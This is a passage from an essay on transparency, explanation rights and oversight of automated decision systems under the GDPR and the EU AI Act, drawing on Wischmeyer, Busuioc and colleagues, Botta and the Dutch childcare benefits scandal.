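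The member states softened both changes. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the new structure for Article 22 in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the member states' negotiating draft of May 2026, keeps the "right not to be subject" and lets controllers refuse access requests as abusive only if they can demonstrate an abusive intention, such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. The draft would still make automation easier by letting a controller treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. It would also exempt some small businesses, such as craftsmen dealing with their clients, from information duties, except where they take automated decisions under Article 22.

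### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

The evidence on how controllers used their freedom before 2025 is discouraging. For *"Please understand we cannot provide further information"* (2022), Alexander Wulf and Ognyan Seizov surveyed 439 people about how they expected to be informed when a system processes their data automatically, then analysed the disclosures of 100 companies and organisations. The disclosures fell short of these expectations, and those that followed the wording of the GDPR were vague and overly general. These findings support Wischmeyer's suspicion that a legal right achieves little by itself. They are weaker evidence against the right that the Court has since defined, because controllers could still argue at the time that they owed only general information.

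The American legal scholar Margot Kaminski makes the best case for keeping an individual right. In *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), she reads the GDPR as combining individual rights with oversight of the companies that build and use the systems, and argues that each supports the other. People affected by a decision know things that a regulator does not, such as that a missed payment was somebody else's. They also have a claim to be treated as people the decision-maker must answer to, and a regulator's audit cannot satisfy that claim.

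Both Court of Justice cases support Kaminski, since each began with one person asking a credit agency for information. But the Austrian case shows how persistent that person may have to be. The customer had already won before the data protection authority and a federal court, but the city of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it thought Dun & Bradstreet had disclosed enough.

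## Who should receive which information, and who should check the system?

The Austrian customer had to go to court to learn anything about the credit check. People wouldn't need to ask if operators had to publish how their systems work. In 2017 New York's city council considered a bill, Int. 1696, that would have required this of city agencies that used automated systems for policing, imposing penalties or targeting services. The agencies would have had to publish the source code on their websites and let people submit data to see what result the system produced. Wischmeyer notes that the law the council finally passed only set up a task force to study how city agencies use algorithms.

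### Why publishing everything is not enough

New Yorkers would have learned little about a machine-learning system from its source code. The code of a neural network mostly describes how to train and run it, while what the network has learned is in its weights, so even a programmer who read every line could not tell which neighbourhoods the system disadvantaged. The bill's other duty was more promising, because a resident could have changed one detail, such as a postcode, and seen whether the result changed. But a fraudster could have used the same test to learn which answers avoid attention.

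Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the general case against relying on disclosure in their 2018 article "Seeing without knowing". They doubt that seeing inside a system is enough for people to understand or change it. An organisation can hide the important facts in a mass of documents, and a system may change faster than anyone can study it. If nobody has the power to act on the information, releasing it achieves little. Wischmeyer also cites Omri Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton, who found in an experiment that simpler privacy notices had little or no effect on what people understood or were willing to disclose.

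In his German essay in Eifert's *Digitale Disruption und Recht* (2020), Wischmeyer agrees that people often expect too much of transparency rules. Some critics say such rules only ever create an illusion of control, but he replies that this is true only if lawmakers do nothing else.

Disclosure can also defeat the purpose of a system. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues warn that tax cheats or terrorists could exploit what they learn about the programs that select people for audits or security checks. In *Reclaiming transparency*, Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022) think this argument is weaker than it looks. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who points out that someone who "games" a credit score by paying off debts really has become more creditworthy. People also cannot change many of the characteristics that systems use, such as a person's past record. The systems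 that are easiest to game tend to rely on poor proxies, such as water consumption as a sign of benefit fraud.

This reply works better for credit than for tax. If a tax office audits everyone who claims more than €5,000 for travel, and publishes that figure, a dishonest taxpayer will claim €4,900. The office has a good reason to hide the figure from taxpayers, but not from an auditor who wants to know whether the rule is fair. Similarly, there is good reason to keep trade secrets and the personal data in a training set from the public, but not from an auditor.

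### Fitting the information to the recipient

Wischmeyer writes in the German essay that operators can adjust very precisely how much they reveal. At a minimum, an authority can state that an AI system contributed to its decision. It can also name the factors that typically matter, describe the system's architecture in more or less detail, or provide enough data for a full audit. He lists legal instruments that lawmakers can scale in the same way. The mildest is a duty to label the use of AI. Others include individual rights of access, information for the general public, reports to supervisory authorities and, for state bodies, freedom-of-information requests.

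The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how much information needs vary between recipients. According to Botta's *Ein KI-Transparenzregister für die öffentliche Verwaltung* (2025), a study of public AI registers, the Dutch authorities began in 2013 to use a self-learning algorithm to estimate which benefit claimants were likely to commit fraud. It treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. The authorities demanded repayment in tens of thousands of cases, mostly without justification, and the profiling came to light only at the end of 2019. Busuioc and colleagues report that officials told people who tried to challenge the system that they could not access the algorithm's inputs.

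The table below applies Wischmeyer's scale to a case like this. The levels of information are his, but their assignment to recipients, the aims and the examples are illustrative.

| Recipient | Aim | Level on Wischmeyer's scale | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A parent accused of fraud | Correct an error or contest the decision | Notice that the authority used AI; typical factors | The income and childcare hours on file, and the fact that a risk score triggered the check |
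| A supervisory authority | Find errors and bias across many cases | Data for a full audit | False accusations by nationality, training data, a log of changes |
| A court with experts | Decide one family's dispute | Architecture; audit data where the dispute requires them | The version of the system that assessed the family and the exact data it processed |
| The public, including journalists and parliament | Debate whether the authority should use the system at all | Notice; a general description | The system's purpose, the number of families flagged and the share wrongly accused |

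A parent could do little with the audit data, which would include other families' private information. An authority could not tell from the parent's letter alone whether the system discriminated.

A French statute of 2016, which Wischmeyer summarises in a note, requires the administration to tell the affected person how far an algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it processed and where they came from, which variables it applied and, where appropriate, with what weights, and which operations it carried out. The explanation must be intelligible and must not reveal legally protected secrets. This is feasible for a short formula but hardly for a neural network, so an administration that takes the duty seriously has a reason to choose a simpler system.

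Wischmeyer expects more transparency from the state than from companies, which have fundamental rights of their own. But he thinks a firm's interests will hardly ever prevail completely, given the public interests at stake and the risks of the technology. Parliament must also protect the rights of people harmed by AI systems, although it has considerable discretion in how it does this. He thinks companies that run privatised public spaces or hold state-like power need stricter rules than other firms.

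This distinction becomes harder to apply when an authority buys its software from a company. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that ministries knew little about algorithms whose development and management they had outsourced. In such cases the responsible minister referred to the supplier. Busuioc and colleagues suggest that public contracts could require suppliers to give up proprietary protection. That seems compatible with Wischmeyer's concern for private rights, since no firm has to sell to the state.

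### Who checks the system?

In another note to the chapter, Wischmeyer objects to equating transparency law with individual rights to information. He sees these rights as one part of a larger structure that governs how information flows through society. In 2018 he had called for review by authorities and courts, and in the German essay he asks more specifically for supervisory authorities with technical expertise and suitably trained courts. He considers access rights and transparency duties worthwhile only as parts of such a reform.

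Reviewers depend on good records. Wischmeyer argues that a duty to give reasons always brings a duty to document. He cites a 2001 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that police who search a home without a warrant because the matter is urgent must record their grounds so that a judge can check them afterwards. Wischmeyer wants operators of AI systems to supply their records in a structured, machine-readable format. An authority that receives a million decisions on paper cannot realistically search them for a pattern.

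Testing for discrimination is also difficult because an auditor who wants to compare how a system treats ethnic groups must know, or at least estimate, who belongs to which group, and EU law restricts the use of such data. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 relax this restriction, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Previously, the Act let only providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. Others may now do so too if it is strictly necessary and they observe certain safeguards, but the amendments do not oblige anyone to look for bias.

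The chapter also cites two proposals that go further. Andrew Tutt's "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017) proposed a specialist American agency that would review certain algorithms before they reached the market, as the Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines. In 2018, Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute proposed that public agencies assess a system's likely effects before using it. Wischmeyer does not include either proposal in his list of reforms, but they would address a weakness in his programme. An authority that reviews only past decisions discovers discrimination after people have suffered it, whereas the Dutch authorities could have tested for the effect of nationality before sending any demands.

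Expert review also makes secrecy easier to manage. An inspector or a court's expert can examine a firm's model under a duty of confidentiality and report only whether it works as the firm claims. The Court of Justice chose a similar solution for trade secrets in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

### How the AI Act distributes information

The AI Act also requires different information for different recipients. It follows the model of EU product safety law, in which manufacturers prepare technical files for inspectors and instructions for users, so the similarity does not show that Wischmeyer influenced it. In the Act, the company that develops a system is its "provider", and the company or authority that uses it is the "deployer".

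| Article | Recipient | Information | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Authorities and bodies that check compliance | Technical documentation of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 13 | Deployers | Instructions for a high-risk system, including its accuracy and limitations | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 50 | People who encounter certain AI systems or their output | Notice that they are dealing with a machine or with artificial content | 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for marking the output of older systems |
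| 71 | The public and, for some entries, only authorities | A database of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |

The amended *Article 113* sets the dates for Articles 11 and 13. The earlier date applies to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and border control, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Article 71 is not postponed, and Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general start date. But the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed, so it is hard to see what anyone must register before December 2027. In December 2026, people therefore have a right to the simplest notices, but the duties that would support a serious review have not begun.

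Orrick explains that the new requirements will cover Annex III systems sold before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them later. Those intended for public authorities must comply even if no one modifies them, but not until 2 August 2030. Wischmeyer's distinction between public and private operators would suggest this stricter treatment of the state.

Article 13 does not directly help a borrower or traveller who has been refused. They have to rely on other provisions, such as Article 86. Busuioc and colleagues, who analysed the draft Act, argue that a provider could meet the Article 13 duty by supplying performance statistics and telling the deployer how to interpret the results, without revealing how its system works inside.

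The database is meant to help the wider public. Botta explains that public authorities will have to register the high-risk systems they use and summarise their assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. In this assessment, which Article 27 requires, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, how people will supervise it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The public will see only the summary. Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed part of the database that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read, so a traveller would not be able to look up a system like iBorderCtrl.

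### A public register for Germany

Botta argues that Germany should supplement the EU database with its own register. Citizens can already file freedom-of-information requests in most German states, but they first have to suspect that an authority uses AI. A register would require the state to disclose that use without being asked.

The Netherlands introduced an algorithm register at the end of 2022 in response to the benefits scandal. Registration is voluntary, though the government plans to make it compulsory. The register lists more than 900 algorithms, and entries can cover a system's purpose, its advantages and drawbacks, the data it uses, its legal basis and how people check its results. Germany's federal register, which opened in early 2025, listed 186 systems when Botta examined it. Some descriptions merely repeated the project's title, the register did not explain its risk categories,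 and it left out the states and municipalities.

Botta wants a compulsory register with much fuller entries that an average citizen can understand. Botta thinks EU law permits this, but that the federal government cannot impose a single nationwide register without a treaty with the sixteen states or a change to the constitution. Botta also thinks the legislature should weigh trade secrets against the public interest case by case, which is close to Wischmeyer's rejection of blanket exemptions.

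The German state of Schleswig-Holstein already requires its authorities to disclose a system's algorithm and underlying data, unless privacy, other people's rights or a public interest in secrecy prevents it. They must also describe in plain language how the system reaches decisions. This gives citizens an explanation they can use as well as giving specialists the technical details.

### The secrecy objection

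Busuioc and colleagues worry that regulators are replacing disclosure with explanation. Disclosure lets outsiders see the original material, such as the model or its training data, while an explanation gives them only what the explainer chooses to include. For AI, the explainer is often the company that built the system. Busuioc and colleagues compare this to the European Central Bank, which responded to demands for openness by offering to explain its reasoning instead of releasing more of its documents.

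The technology makes the problem worse, because developers often explain a complex model by building a second, simpler model that imitates it. This second model may weigh the factors differently or use different ones. Rudin argues that it can never be completely faithful, because if it were, nobody would need the original. As with counterfactuals, a provider can choose the method that gives the most flattering explanation. Researchers have shown that a model's owner can manipulate explanations to hide bias from outside auditors. If companies can satisfy the law with such explanations, they can keep the model itself secret.

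The article lists Wischmeyer among the writers who doubt the value of disclosure, because he says that information measures fail to give affected people a sense of agency. This is at best half of his position, since the German essay limits the criticism to laws that rely on transparency alone. The auditors he proposes would also examine data and systems themselves, so they would not have to trust the provider's explanation.

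The objection is stronger against confidential expert review. If only an authority may see the evidence, the public has to trust that authority. Busuioc and colleagues note that under the draft Act authorities could obtain training data and, where necessary, source code, but confidentiality rules limited what they could pass on to researchers or campaigners. The authorities would also depend heavily on providers to report their own failures. Busuioc and colleagues want journalists, researchers and advocacy groups to be able to act as "fire alarms" that alert regulators to problems. Article 85 of the final Act goes some way towards this by letting people complain to the supervisory authorities. But people have to notice a problem before they can complain about it, which is difficult if the system is in the closed part of the database.

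Marco Almada, one of the three authors, later took a more conciliatory position. His *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) accepts that publishing source code may do little for understanding and that providers can manipulate explanations. It concludes that disclosure is a precondition for explanation, not an alternative to it. Wischmeyer's proposal can accommodate this if an authority holds the original model and checks the simplified account the company gives customers. The remaining disagreement is about how much the public should see. The Dutch case favours Busuioc and her colleagues on this point, because the authority using the algorithm knew about it for years, and journalists and members of parliament did much to expose the scandal.

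### Do the authorities have the staff?

Wischmeyer's proposal also depends on experts, who are in short supply. One of his notes cites another chapter of the book on the "potentially prohibitive" costs of expertise. Busuioc and colleagues expected the authorities enforcing the AI Act to be significantly short of money and specialists.

The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the European Union's rules for high-risk AI systems, partly confirm these fears. They mention delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that will supervise AI systems and assess their compliance. The regulation also moves some of the supervision to the Commission's AI Office. According to Orrick, the office alone will supervise systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms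 and search engines. It can carry out inspections and recover its costs when it finds a violation.

Centralising oversight may help with the largest companies, since one office can employ specialists that 27 countries would otherwise compete for. It helps less when a local benefits office buys a risk-scoring tool from a small supplier. If the national authority has nobody who can test that tool, it will have to accept the supplier's account of how the tool works.
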